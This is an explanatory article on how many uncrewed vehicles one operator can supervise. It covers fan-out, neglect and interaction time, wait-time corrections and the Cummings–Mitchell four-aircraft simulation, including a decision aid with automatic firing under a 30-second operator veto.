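# How many uncrewed vehicles one operator can supervise: fan-out, neglect time and queueing models

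## The question and its basic terms

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes from time to time while automation handles the moment-to-moment control. For example, an operator supervises a drone by giving it a list of points to visit, letting its autopilot fly the route and changing the list if the weather worsens. Flying the same drone with a joystick is manual control. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) cites a book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan as the seminal work on the subject.

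A supervised vehicle needs nothing from its operator for stretches of time, which the operator can use to look after other vehicles. Engineers call the number of vehicles one operator is responsible for the span of control, and they have studied for more than two decades how large it can be for ground robots, aircraft and boats. The limit depends on the vehicle, the task, the interface and how much delay the mission can tolerate. An analyst can estimate it for a given case by measuring how much attention a vehicle takes, calculating how many vehicles one operator could handle, and checking the result against the performance of real operators.

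### Why armed forces want more aircraft per operator

An uncrewed aircraft still has a crew on the ground. The survey chapter *Teams* describes a typical crew of at least two people, a pilot who handles navigation and control and a second operator who handles the cameras and other payload. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it flies a pre-programmed path. A force that buys large numbers of drones with these staffing needs also has to find and train the people to run them.

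Speed is another motive. Pasika, a Ukrainian system, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there until an operator assigns them targets, so they are already in place when needed. In the same Straits Times article, a Ukrainian National Guard operator credited Pasika with stopping massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to halt. This is one user's account rather than a measurement.

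In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and its partners opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that would let a commander direct a whole fleet. The software had to turn voice, text or touch input into instructions for many kinds of vehicle (DIU, 2026). The aim was to move away from needing at least one trained operator per drone for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Evaluators have since put the entries through live tests, with operator workload among the criteria. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that the department plans to publish results only when the competition ends, so there is not yet public evidence from the programme on how many vehicles one person can handle with such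 software.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on commanding several drones in ordinary language, points out that more drones shorten a mission, but each one needs a route and each video stream needs someone to watch it. Whether one person can keep up depends on how long each drone can go without attention, compared with how long the operator needs to attend to it.

### Neglect time, interaction time and related terms

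Neglect time is the expected time an operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the operator must spend on the vehicle to restore its performance. Crandall and colleagues call this pair of values neglect tolerance. These values hold only for a particular vehicle, interface, task and threshold. For example, an operator who wants a search robot to stay near its best speed must return to it sooner than one who accepts half that speed.

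Interaction time includes a good deal of thinking, and operating the controls may be its smallest part. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, count the time an operator takes to diagnose a problem, solve it and communicate the solution to the vehicle.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* illustrates the extremes with two familiar machines. A car needs steering almost all the time it is moving, so its neglect time is close to zero and nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run by itself for days or months. If it runs for thirty days after one day of setup, a technician could set up thirty more robots before having to return to it.

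Most uncrewed vehicles need less attention than a car but more than a factory robot. Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention (its interaction time) and can then run unattended for 100 seconds (its neglect time). In those 100 seconds, the operator can attend to five more identical drones for 20 seconds each before the first needs attention again. One person can therefore supervise at most six such drones. Researchers call this number fan-out, and the most common formula for it is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one.

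Busy time, or utilization, is the share of working time the operator spends on tasks. One of these drones takes 20 seconds out of every 120, or about 17 percent of the operator's time. Three drones take half of the operator's time, and six take all of it, leaving no time for breaks, radio calls or thinking about the mission as a whole.

Situation awareness means that the operator perceives what is happening, understands it and projects what will happen next. An operator might see that a drone's battery is at 30 percent, understand that the headwind is draining it faster than planned, and foresee that the drone will not get home unless it turns back within five minutes. Supervising many vehicles makes each of these steps harder. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, attributes part of the difficulty to interfaces that scatter information over separate camera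 feeds, data panels and flat maps. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness can fall through boredom and complacency as well as through overload. An operator who does not know that a vehicle has a problem will not start to fix it, even if the busy-time figure suggests there is plenty of time to do so.

Level of automation means how much of a decision or action the machine takes over. It ranges from software that filters data or offers a recommendation while a person decides, to software that decides and acts with no person involved. A higher level usually lengthens neglect time, so estimates of span of control change as vehicles improve. It can also leave the operator with a poorer understanding of events when something unexpected happens, so a longer neglect time does not necessarily mean that one person can supervise more vehicles.

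### Three meanings of "how many"

The number of vehicles one operator can supervise may mean any of three quantities, which can differ widely for the same vehicle.

The theoretical upper bound is the number of vehicles one operator could supervise if nothing went wrong with the timing. For the imaginary drone, it is six. Cummings and Mitchell describe the bound given by the fan-out formula as ideal because the formula assumes that the system responds instantly and the person causes no delay. *Teams* calls fan-out only a guideline for designers. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argued that the robot's ability sets the bound, while the number a team achieves also depends on the human. Their study found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated that number.

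The performance plateau is the number of vehicles beyond which adding more stops helping the team. An experimenter finds it by increasing the number of vehicles and recording how much of the task people complete. In the idealized calculation, a seventh drone adds nothing because the operator is already working without pause, and each drone now sits idle for 20 seconds per round. Experimental results are less clear-cut. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes Olsen and Wood's user studies as showing a plateau at about eight simulated robots, with diminishing returns after that, and adds that some tasks have no plateau. Performance may fall if the surplus vehicles still need attention.

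Performance can also plateau for reasons unrelated to the operator. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a search with only two targets, where a third robot is useless however well the operator copes. They also noted that robots that all start in the same corner get in one another's way. In either case, an experimenter would be wrong to conclude from the plateau that the operator had reached a limit.

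The working limit is the number of vehicles per operator that a commander, regulator or safety authority will allow in routine operation. It has to leave room for tired operators and several problems arriving together, and it should depend on what happens when the operator is late. A search robot that waits a minute for instructions wastes only that minute, but an aircraft flying towards a defended area may be lost in the same time. If the authority caps the operator's busy time at 70 percent, a figure that appears often in this literature, the limit for the imaginary drone falls from six to four.

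*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023), but that the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. The result shows that supervising 100 robots is possible, but not that it is safe to plan staffing around that number. Regulation can also set stricter limits than engineering does. *GURU* attributes the current US constraint on direct control of uncrewed aircraft to regulation rather than a universal technical limit.

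### What the simplest models assume

The count of six for the imaginary drone rests on three assumptions, and the simplest models in the field share them.

If the vehicles are alike, one neglect time and one interaction time describe the whole fleet. In a mixed fleet, each type has its own values, and switching between types takes the operator extra effort. Olsen and Goodrich observed that someone who switches to a different kind of robot must recall the robot's situation and also adjust mentally to what it can and cannot do.

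Crandall and colleagues call robots independent only if one cannot do another's job and the performance of one does not depend on the performance of another. Many military uses do not meet this definition. In the Ukrainian company Swarmer's first reported success, a single operator controlled one scout and two bombers, using the scout to find a target that the bombers then engaged. A delay in handling the scout holds up all three aircraft, and treating them as three separate demands on the operator would miss this dependence.

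The assumption that the operator attends to the drones one at a time is too strict for simple acts, since a person can glance at one screen while typing a command on another, but it is close to the truth for difficult decisions. Cummings and Mitchell describe people as serial processors in complex problem-solving, who can switch quickly between tasks but solve only one hard problem at a time. Any run of hard problems therefore forms a queue. If three of the imaginary drones need attention at the same moment and each takes 20 seconds, the second waits 20 seconds and the third waits 40. This can happen even when the operator makes no mistakes, and the operator may still have plenty of time to spare over the hour. The delay arises because the drones need attention at the same time, and the fan-out formula ignores such timing because it works with averages.

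Newer command software also weakens the assumption that an operator attends to one vehicle at a time. The guidance for the DIU challenge includes orders such as placing five craft in formation with a single phrase. When one instruction moves five vehicles, dividing the operator's time by the number of vehicles no longer describes the work, at least until the vehicles develop separate problems.

### Why a count alone misleads

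In a 2008 review of simulations, Cummings and Mitchell found that operators had controlled 1 to 12 aircraft and 1 to 8 ground vehicles. These figures are dated, but the wide range is still instructive because the studies covered different levels of autonomy. Someone who is directly flying an aircraft has little attention left for a second one, but someone who only changes its goals may manage several, so an average would not describe either operator.

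In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, whose command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, and said that a single person controlled the fleet. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* cautioned that nobody had independently verified the claims. The software in the demonstration reportedly coordinated the reconnaissance, chose the target and sent the drones by itself. Even if the claims are accurate, the figure of 96 would therefore be weak evidence of how many drones one person could understand or correct in flight, because it counts the drones that person can command with a single order.

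A smaller American test raises a similar difficulty. In January 2026 the Pentagon released video of four drones, one leading and three attacking, that struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that one operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. In that sense one person directed four aircraft, but the operator did most of the work before the attack and had little opportunity to supervise strikes so close together.

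The people a count leaves out also matter. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in OFFSET, a swarm programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Besides its swarm operator, the team had a swarm commander who set objectives and planned the mission, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support personnel. Reporting that "one operator" ran the swarm would describe the role correctly but mislead readers about the staffing. Some researchers, according to *Teams*, think the usual question is badly posed when robots serve mainly to gather information. Others would reverse it and ask how many people it takes to manage a fixed number of robots efficiently, with humans handing vehicles to one another as the load shifts. That is probably the more useful question for a force planning its manpower, though answering it still requires knowing how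 much attention each vehicle takes.

An analyst begins by measuring neglect time and interaction time and computing fan-out from them. The analyst then corrects the result for the time vehicles spend waiting, models the operator as a queue, sets a ceiling on busy time and predicts which vehicle the operator will attend to when several need help. The analyst adjusts the number again if the vehicles must cooperate, tests it with human operators and revises it as the vehicles become more autonomous. The analyst has a basis for setting a working limit, or for extending the method to a different load on the same person, such as approving weapon engagements, only after these steps.

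## Measuring neglect time and interaction time, and computing fan-out

Neglect time depends on the task and the interface as well as the drone, so an analyst has to measure it in trials with people. In 2005, Crandall and colleagues published a method for measuring both neglect time and interaction time in trials where each person supervises only one or two robots. The analyst can then calculate fan-out from the two times with simple arithmetic, but the result is only as accurate as those measurements.

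### Setting up the trials

The analyst first fixes the task and the difficulty of the surroundings. In the largest study by Crandall and colleagues, 40 students who had never driven the robots guided a simulated one through mazes to a goal. Software rated the complexity of the robot's surroundings from 0 to 1, based on how much the paths branched and how cluttered they were. The difficulty of the area matters more than its size. Olsen and Goodrich expected a robot to tolerate neglect equally well in a much larger area if the obstacles were no denser.

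The analyst also needs a measure of the robot's performance at each moment. Crandall and colleagues took the distance by which the robot had shortened its route to the goal and divided it by the distance it could have covered at its top speed of 30 inches per second. A robot that gets 15 inches closer in one second scores 0.5, a stationary robot scores 0, and a robot moving away from its goal has a negative score. They measured distance along the shortest open route. With straight-line distance, a robot driving into a dead end near its goal would score well until it had to back out, and Olsen and Goodrich had warned that measures of current progress can mislead in this way. Finding the shortest route requires a complete map, which a simulator has and a real search team usually lacks.

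The threshold is the lowest score acceptable for the mission. It affects only how the analyst interprets the results, so the same set of trials can be used with several thresholds.

Crandall and colleagues used a secondary task to keep operators away from a robot, because operators who were free to return whenever they thought best would have provided little data on long periods of neglect. Participants attended to a robot for as long as they wished, then clicked a button. The computer then barred them from that robot for a random period and gave them a second robot to guide or, when both robots were off limits, two-digit addition and subtraction problems. These problems replaced the robot's sensor data on the screen so that participants could not keep monitoring the robot.

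The study compared three forms of control. With a joystick, the operator steered while the robot avoided obstacles, and the computer kept the operator away for 10 seconds at a time. With junction commands, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction and then had to leave it for 5 to 30 seconds. With waypoints, the operator gave the robot a series of points to drive to and had to leave it for 10 to 60 seconds. The participants completed 120 ten-minute sessions in total, but *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) showed that an analyst can approximate the results with only a few trials.

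The secondary task may affect the result. Someone who has just been doing arithmetic may understand a robot's situation faster than someone who has just been helping another robot in difficulty. Crandall and colleagues did not examine this effect, so the secondary task should ideally be the work that operators will do between visits to a vehicle.

### Reading the two times off the curves

The trials produce two curves. The neglect-impact curve shows how average performance falls over time after the operator turns away, and the interface-efficiency curve shows how it recovers over time after the operator turns back. In mazes with a complexity of 0.35, robots following waypoints were still working at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots under the other two forms of control had by then stopped, or nearly stopped, making progress. The joystick brought a robot back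 to its best performance fastest, but the operator could hardly leave that robot unattended.

To find neglect time, the analyst uses the neglect-impact curve to see when the robot's performance would fall to the threshold, then subtracts the switch cost, because performance may keep falling during that time. The switch cost is the time an operator needs to understand a robot's situation after turning back to it. If the imaginary drone would reach its threshold after 105 seconds and the operator needs 5 seconds to understand its situation, the neglect time is 100 seconds.

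Interaction time is the average time people spent on a robot after neglecting it for that long, including the seconds they took to orient themselves. Crandall and colleagues estimated the switch cost from the delay before performance began to rise substantially, and cautioned that this estimate may not always be accurate.

A higher performance threshold shortens neglect time because the drone's falling performance reaches it sooner. If a stricter threshold cut the imaginary drone's neglect time to 50 seconds and its interaction time to 16, one person could supervise four drones instead of six. A lower threshold lengthens neglect time but may not let one person supervise more drones, because a drone that has strayed further from its task can take longer to correct. If neglect time rose to 150 seconds and interaction time to 30, the limit would still be six drones, and they would perform worse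 on average.

In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) tested two forms of control and found that, under each, the robot's performance peaked at a certain level of operator attention and declined when attention increased further.

Both curves show averages, and an average may be the wrong basis for a threshold when the consequences of failure are serious. If the mean neglect time is 100 seconds, some drones may still get into trouble after 40. Crandall and colleagues suggest instead choosing a threshold that makes the analyst, for example, 90 percent confident that the robot will not fail. For a drone that sometimes fails early, this would mean a shorter neglect time and a smaller fleet.

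Times measured in a simulator may also not hold for real vehicles. Crandall and colleagues repeated the trials with eight people driving a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the secondary task. Waypoint control still tolerated neglect better than junction commands, but its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The real robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints the operator had put on the map.

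### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Crandall and colleagues compute fan-out as the number of interactions that fit into one neglect period, plus one for the original robot:

FO = NT / IT + 1

For the imaginary drone, fan-out is 100/20 + 1 = 6. The analyst rounds a fractional result down, because an operator with time for only half an interaction cannot take on another drone.

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same formula from the operator's side. They call the share of a person's time that one robot takes up its robot attention demand, or RAD:

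RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

For the imaginary drone, this is 17 percent, the same as its share of busy time. Fan-out is 1 divided by this share, which again gives six. With one drone, the remaining 83 percent of the operator's time is free time.

Better autonomy can lengthen neglect time without reducing attention demand. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time but accepts instructions only as statements in formal logic. Writing those statements could take so long that the operator has less free time than before. They also note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but does not help a team that wants to reach its target quickly.

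Experimenters can measure indirectly how much attention a robot takes by looking at the operator's free time. In an early study that Crandall describes, four people drove a real robot around one floor of a university building while doing sums. The experimenters first tested each person's arithmetic and gave easier problems to anyone who got fewer than 60 percent right. After a practice run, the participants drove the course as quickly as they safely could while solving as many problems as possible, then did the same with a different form of control. They decided when to call up the next problem, so the number they solved reflected how much attention they had left over from driving. According to Olsen and Goodrich, they solved many more when the robot helped with the steering.

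A count of sums is not a measurement in seconds, however, and nobody can observe exactly when an operator is thinking about a robot. For this reason, Olsen and Goodrich write their formulas with interaction effort in place of interaction time. Interaction effort is a number without units that represents how much work a robot demands of its operator. It can be worked out from either free time (FT) or fan-out:

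IE = NT × (1 − FT) / FT

IE = NT / (FO − 1)

With the imaginary drone's exact values, both formulas give 20. In practice, the two methods use different measurements, and their results are not directly comparable. Interaction effort is useful for testing whether a new interface is easier to use than an old one. It is less useful for deciding how many drones to assign to a person, which requires an interaction time in seconds. An analyst who calculates interaction effort from a measured fan-out also cannot use it to predict that fan-out, because the reasoning would be circular.

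### The formula based on activity time

Olsen and Wood use a different formula:

FO = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) is the time a vehicle makes useful progress between one command and the next command or stop. It differs from neglect time because a vehicle may go on working while the operator attends to it. An operator who distrusts a robot's distance sensor, for example, may watch the robot to make sure it stops in the right place. The robot is active during that time, but the operator is not neglecting it. Olsen and Wood express the relationship as follows:

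AT = O × IT + NT

Here O is the overlap, the share of interaction time in which the vehicle is also active. A car has an overlap of 1, since it is moving nearly all the time the driver is steering. A factory robot that stands still during setup has an overlap of 0.

Substituting this expression into Olsen and Wood's formula gives FO = O + NT/IT, which equals NT/IT + 1 only when the overlap is 1. If the imaginary drone keeps searching while the operator gives it new instructions, its activity time is 120 seconds and both formulas give six. If it hovers until the operator has finished, its activity time is 100 seconds and Olsen and Wood's formula gives five.

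The operator can supervise six drones in either case. If drones hover during interactions, the one receiving attention is idle, so only five are working at any moment. NT/IT + 1 therefore gives the number of vehicles the operator can supervise, and AT/IT gives the average number working. This fits how Olsen and Wood measured fan-out. They gave people more robots than they were likely to need and counted at regular intervals how many were active.

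The two formulas' results never differ by more than one vehicle. That difference matters little for a fleet of 20 but a good deal when a vehicle's neglect time and interaction time are equal, because one formula can then give a fan-out of two and the other a fan-out of one.

### Testing a team of unlike vehicles

An analyst can test whether one person could manage a team of different vehicles, even though a single fan-out figure cannot describe such a team. In their 2003 paper, Crandall and colleagues add up the attention demands of all the robots and reject any team whose total exceeds 1.0, or 100 percent of the operator's time. The 2005 paper instead requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to the rest of the team.

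These conditions can give different answers. Suppose an operator has a ground robot that needs frequent help, a boat that needs help rarely but for longer, and two of the imaginary drones.

| Vehicle | Neglect time (s) | Interaction time (s) | Attention demand | Time to attend to the other three (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 100 | 20 | 17% | 90 |
| Drone 2 | 100 | 20 | 17% | 90 |
| Ground robot | 60 | 30 | 33% | 80 |
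| Boat | 300 | 40 | 12% | 70 |

The team fails the condition on neglect times, even though the attention demands add up to only about 78 percent of the operator's time. The ground robot can run alone for only 60 seconds, and the operator needs 80 to attend to the other three vehicles. With one drone fewer, the operator would need exactly 60 seconds for the other vehicles, and the team would just pass.

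A total above 100 percent rules a team out because the work takes more time than the operator has. A team with a lower total may still be infeasible, since one vehicle may need help while the operator is busy with a long task on another. The condition on neglect times catches that problem but can be too strict. In this example, the boat needs attention only once every 340 seconds, so on most rounds the operator can skip it and reach the ground robot in time.

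An analyst can also use the limit on total attention to decide how to run a team. Each choice of threshold gives a robot a different neglect time, interaction time and average performance. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich considered every combination of these choices, discarded those that would take more time than the operator has, and used the best remaining combination to predict the team's performance. They assumed that the robots' tasks are independent and that the operator deals with one robot at a time.

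### The four parts of interaction time

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into monitoring and selection, context switching, problem solving, and command entry. This division helps a designer decide what to improve and shows why interaction time may change with fleet size.

Monitoring and selection means reviewing the vehicles and deciding which one to help next. Software can make the choice, but a poor choice wastes more time than the software saves. With a fixed rotation, a vehicle in trouble has to wait for its turn, while software that picks the vehicle that seems to need help most may pick badly. Olsen and Goodrich compare this with a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard keeps seeing trees in the car park.

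Context switching is the work of recalling what a vehicle was doing and finding out what has happened to it since. An operator who returns to a ground robot sees the view from its front camera but must remember, or look up, what is beside and behind it. Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the largest reason fan-out has an upper limit, however capable the robots are. Better displays can shorten it by keeping the missing information on the screen. Software that selects the next vehicle automatically may lengthen it, because the operator does not know why that vehicle was chosen.

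Problem solving depends mainly on the difficulty of the task and on what the operator believes the vehicle can do. A suggested route can save the operator from planning one, but a bad suggestion is a distraction. Even in command entry, most of the effort goes into translating an intention into inputs the software accepts. For instance, an operator who wants a drone to look behind a building may have to enter a position, a height and a camera angle.

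Monitoring, selection and context switching all tend to take longer as the number of vehicles grows, so an interaction time measured with one or two vehicles is probably too short for a larger fleet. Suppose each additional drone adds one second to the imaginary drone's interaction time of 20 seconds. With five drones, an interaction takes 24 seconds and the formula gives 100/24 + 1 = 5.2, so five drones are feasible. With six, an interaction takes 25 seconds and the formula gives exactly five, so six are too many. The analyst should repeat the calculation for each fleet size, using the interaction time for that size.

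### Why neglect time cannot be measured without a user

Olsen and Wood at first tried to measure neglect time from the robot alone. They placed a simulated robot at a random point, gave it a random goal, and recorded how long it ran before it arrived or stopped making progress. The averages did not fit their fan-out formula. When they reviewed videotapes of people using the robots, they found that the method consistently overestimated neglect time.

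Users often saw that a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it well before it got stuck. They also did not trust the robots to get around small obstacles on their own, so they set nearby goals they were confident the robots could reach. In both cases, users returned to a robot sooner than its abilities required. The researchers also lacked a good measure of how much of a robot's activity took place while the user was attending to it.

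Suppose the imaginary drone had a neglect time of 160 seconds in trials without an operator, but real operators returned to it after 100 seconds. The predicted number of drones one person could supervise would be nine based on the first figure and six based on the second.

Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from the user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. This fitted their formula better and was easier to measure, since they could record it from actual use. Their simulated robots stopped when they met an obstacle, so it was easy to see when they were no longer active. But a more capable robot may take a detour to avoid a threat, and software cannot always tell whether it is still making useful progress.

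Activity time depends on the operator as well as the robot. The simulated robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real ones less and return to them sooner. An early return may be good supervision, as when the operator sees a dead end that the robot cannot detect, or it may be unnecessary. Activity time does not distinguish these cases, but an analyst needs to know which is more common before deciding whether to improve the robot or train the operator. Perkins and colleagues' 2025 revision of the model makes a related distinction between how long a robot can run alone and how long the operator thinks it can.

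### How errors in the two times change the answer

The table shows how many imaginary drones one person could supervise if the true times differed from the estimates of 100 and 20 seconds.

| True neglect time (s) | True interaction time (s) | Formula result | Whole drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 80 | 20 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 3.5 | 3 |
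| 80 | 25 | 4.2 | 4 |

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving neglect time reduces it as much as doubling interaction time. But an error of a given number of seconds matters more in interaction time. If the true neglect time is 10 seconds shorter than estimated, fan-out falls from 6 to 5.5, whereas if the true interaction time is 10 seconds longer, it falls to 4.3. Interaction time is also harder to measure, because the operator spends so much of it thinking. Modest errors in both times can add up. In the last row, neglect time is 20 percent shorter than estimated and interaction time is 25 percent longer, so the operator can handle two fewer drones.

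An analyst who overestimates fan-out gives the operator more work than they can finish on time. If six drones need 25 seconds of attention each, a full round takes 150 seconds. If each drone needs attention again 125 seconds after the start of its previous interaction, it waits 25 seconds every round.

Even accurate averages can give an optimistic picture. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, gives running and intervention times for a single robot on four tasks and estimates the load from ten robots sharing one operator. On a test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of a person's time. Ten such robots would occupy the operator for about 31 percent of the time, or only 8.5 percent on the least demanding task. By the fan-out formula, one person could look after more than 30 robots on the test-tube task and more than 110 on the least demanding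 one, but the paper does not make that claim. Nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper cautions that the average load does not limit how many robots may call for help at once or how long they would have to wait.

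## Correcting fan-out for the time vehicles wait

The fan-out formula leaves out the time a vehicle spends below its performance threshold before the operator attends to it. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the formula and measured it in a simulator. Including it lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent.

### Three sources of delay

A vehicle in difficulty waits while the operator works on its problem. Suppose a drone is heading for a newly discovered missile site. The operator has to study the map and choose another route, and the drone keeps flying towards the site until it receives the new route. Cummings and Mitchell call this delay interaction wait time. Not all interaction time is waiting, because the drone loses nothing if the operator reroutes it well before it is in danger.

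A vehicle may also have to wait while the operator helps another one. Lastly, it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed its problem, and noticing can take from seconds to minutes. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, point out that operators find gradual faults harder to catch than sudden ones. An engine failure changes a drone's behaviour at once, whereas a drifting navigation system may take it off course so slowly that nobody notices when it has gone too far.

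### Adding the waits to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell's corrected formula is:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) is the time a vehicle spends in the queue plus the time it spends unnoticed. It excludes waiting during the interaction, because interaction time (IT) already includes that.

If the imaginary drone waits 20 seconds each time it needs help, its fan-out is 100/(20 + 20) + 1 = 3.5, compared with 6 without waiting. One person can then supervise three drones instead of six.

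Cummings and Mitchell put waiting in the denominator because it begins after the neglect time has ended, when the operator should already be attending to the vehicle. In effect, waiting lengthens the interaction. Adding the 20 seconds to neglect time instead would give (100 + 20)/20 + 1 = 7, so waiting would appear to increase the number of drones one person can supervise. Fan-out is supposed to count only vehicles that the operator can keep above the threshold, and although drones that wait longer request help less often, they would spend the extra time below it.

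The corrected formula still only approximates the operator's time. While one drone waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as the other drone's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

The neglect, interaction and wait times must all be averages for one round. If a drone needs help ten times in a session and waits 200 seconds in total, the analyst should enter a wait time of 20 seconds.

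### The four-aircraft experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in a simulated mission to destroy enemy air defences. Each participant supervised four identical aircraft that flew themselves along planned routes. Participants watched the aircraft's progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the experiment, gave the commands to arm and fire.

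Twelve people took part, ten men and two women. Nine were officer trainees or serving officers, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft on real missions. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard in a practice mission before the test.

Each participant then completed two 30-minute sessions, each with 19 targets. The simulation ran at about four times real speed. At every target, the operator had a 10-second window to arm the weapon, then a 20-second window to fire it. One session had 7 events that required replanning and the other had 13, some of them in clusters of two or three within a minute. For example, a new target might appear, or an aircraft might develop a fault and have to return to base. Operators also had to answer typed questions from a simulated commander when they had time.

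The researchers assigned three participants to each of four levels of decision support:

| Level | How the operator saw the schedule | Additional help | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Table of times and next actions | None | Operator |
| Passive | Colour-coded timeline | None | Operator |
| Active | Colour-coded timeline | Highlighted busy periods and suggested which strikes to delay | Operator |
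| Super active | Colour-coded timeline | None | Software, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

Mitchell and colleagues describe how the team reconstructed the waits from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and observers' notes. A wait began when, for instance, an aircraft flew into a threat area, and ended when the operator gave the command that corrected the problem. The team counted a wait as interaction wait if the operator was attending to that aircraft, and as queue wait if the operator was busy with another aircraft and turned to this one straight afterwards. They counted any other wait as unnoticed.

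### How long the aircraft waited

Most of the waiting fell into the unnoticed category in both sessions:

| Type of wait | Mean per session (s) | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 | 32% | 17% |
| Queue | 35.0 | 5% | 11% |
| Unnoticed | 263.7 | 63% | 72% |

The times in the table are total waiting times per 30-minute session, averaged over all participants and both workloads. The unnoticed total ranged from 10 seconds in one session to almost 14 minutes in another. On average, at least one aircraft was waiting during 346 seconds of the session, or about 19 percent of the time.

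The busier session increased queueing and unnoticed waiting but had no statistically clear effect on interaction waiting. A designer who focused on faster command entry would therefore have missed the largest source of delay.

Mitchell and colleagues scored each session on targets destroyed, damage assessments completed and mistakes made. Unnoticed waiting had the strongest correlation with this score, at −0.89, compared with −0.59 for queueing and −0.26 for interaction waiting. Part of that relationship follows from the scoring method, because a missed target both lowered the score and added a fixed 30 seconds to the waiting time.

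The figures of 63 and 72 percent are probably upper estimates of how much waiting came from a loss of situation awareness, because the unnoticed category contains all the waiting that the team could not assign to the other two. One overloaded operator tried several wrong routes for an aircraft, gave up on its targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes while he kept two other aircraft close to their planned routes. The classification rule counts such time as unnoticed even if the operator deliberately left one aircraft waiting so that he could manage the others.

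### The effect on predicted capacity

Cummings and Mitchell compared the two formulas using the waits from the busier session. The corrected formula gave a capacity 36 percent lower with super active support and up to 67 percent lower with the less effective kinds of support.

For the imaginary drone, a fall of 36 percent would reduce fan-out from 6 to 3.8, and a fall of 67 percent would reduce it to 2. In the formula, these results correspond to waits of about 15 and 82 seconds per round. Even short waits lower the estimate a great deal when the interaction itself is short, so the first 15 seconds of waiting remove more than two drones, while the next 67 remove fewer than two.

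### Why the active aid made supervision harder

The researchers expected the passive and active aids to produce the least unnoticed waiting, because operators would have some help but still handle the aircraft themselves. But in the busier session, the active aid produced the most. Its users also scored significantly lower than users of the super active system, although neither group differed clearly from the other two groups.

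The active aid highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and recommended postponing particular strikes. To postpone one, the operator had to ask for permission, wait five seconds for the reply and, if refused, ask again. The chance of approval depended on how far ahead of the deadline the operator asked:

P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the time remaining in seconds. A request had an 86 percent chance of success if made 15 minutes ahead and a 12 percent chance if made one minute ahead. Participants did not know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed. Many kept asking until the last possible moment, although they would have done better to give up the target and get the aircraft to its next one on time.

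An approved delay could also create a new conflict later in the schedule, which the aid would highlight. Operators fixated on improving the whole timetable and stopped looking at the map. Some sent aircraft straight through threat areas, and others tried to fire on a target that the timeline showed as due while the aircraft was circling elsewhere. Neglected problems accumulated, and long queues formed late in the session when several difficult changes to the plan arrived together.

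People with the plain table avoided this problem. Comparing the schedules of several aircraft took so much work that they never tried to even out their future workload, and they requested delays only for deadlines they were about to miss. They also had to keep looking from the table to the clock on the map display, so they saw the aircraft more often.

Mitchell and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to this design. The aid did not limit how many busy periods it highlighted or how far ahead they could be, and it did not show how uncertain its predictions were. A version that showed only the next few minutes might have worked much better. The experiment does show that an analyst cannot assume advice reduces waiting, because an operator may spend more time on the advice than it saves.

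### Automatic firing with a 30-second veto

The super active system used management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. Before each arming or firing, a box with a countdown of up to 30 seconds appeared beside the timeline.

This removed many routine commands, and total waiting was lower than with any other level of support, but predicted capacity fell by 36 percent. The operator had to change routes and decide whether each strike was appropriate, and an aircraft whose plan needed changing could still wait unnoticed.

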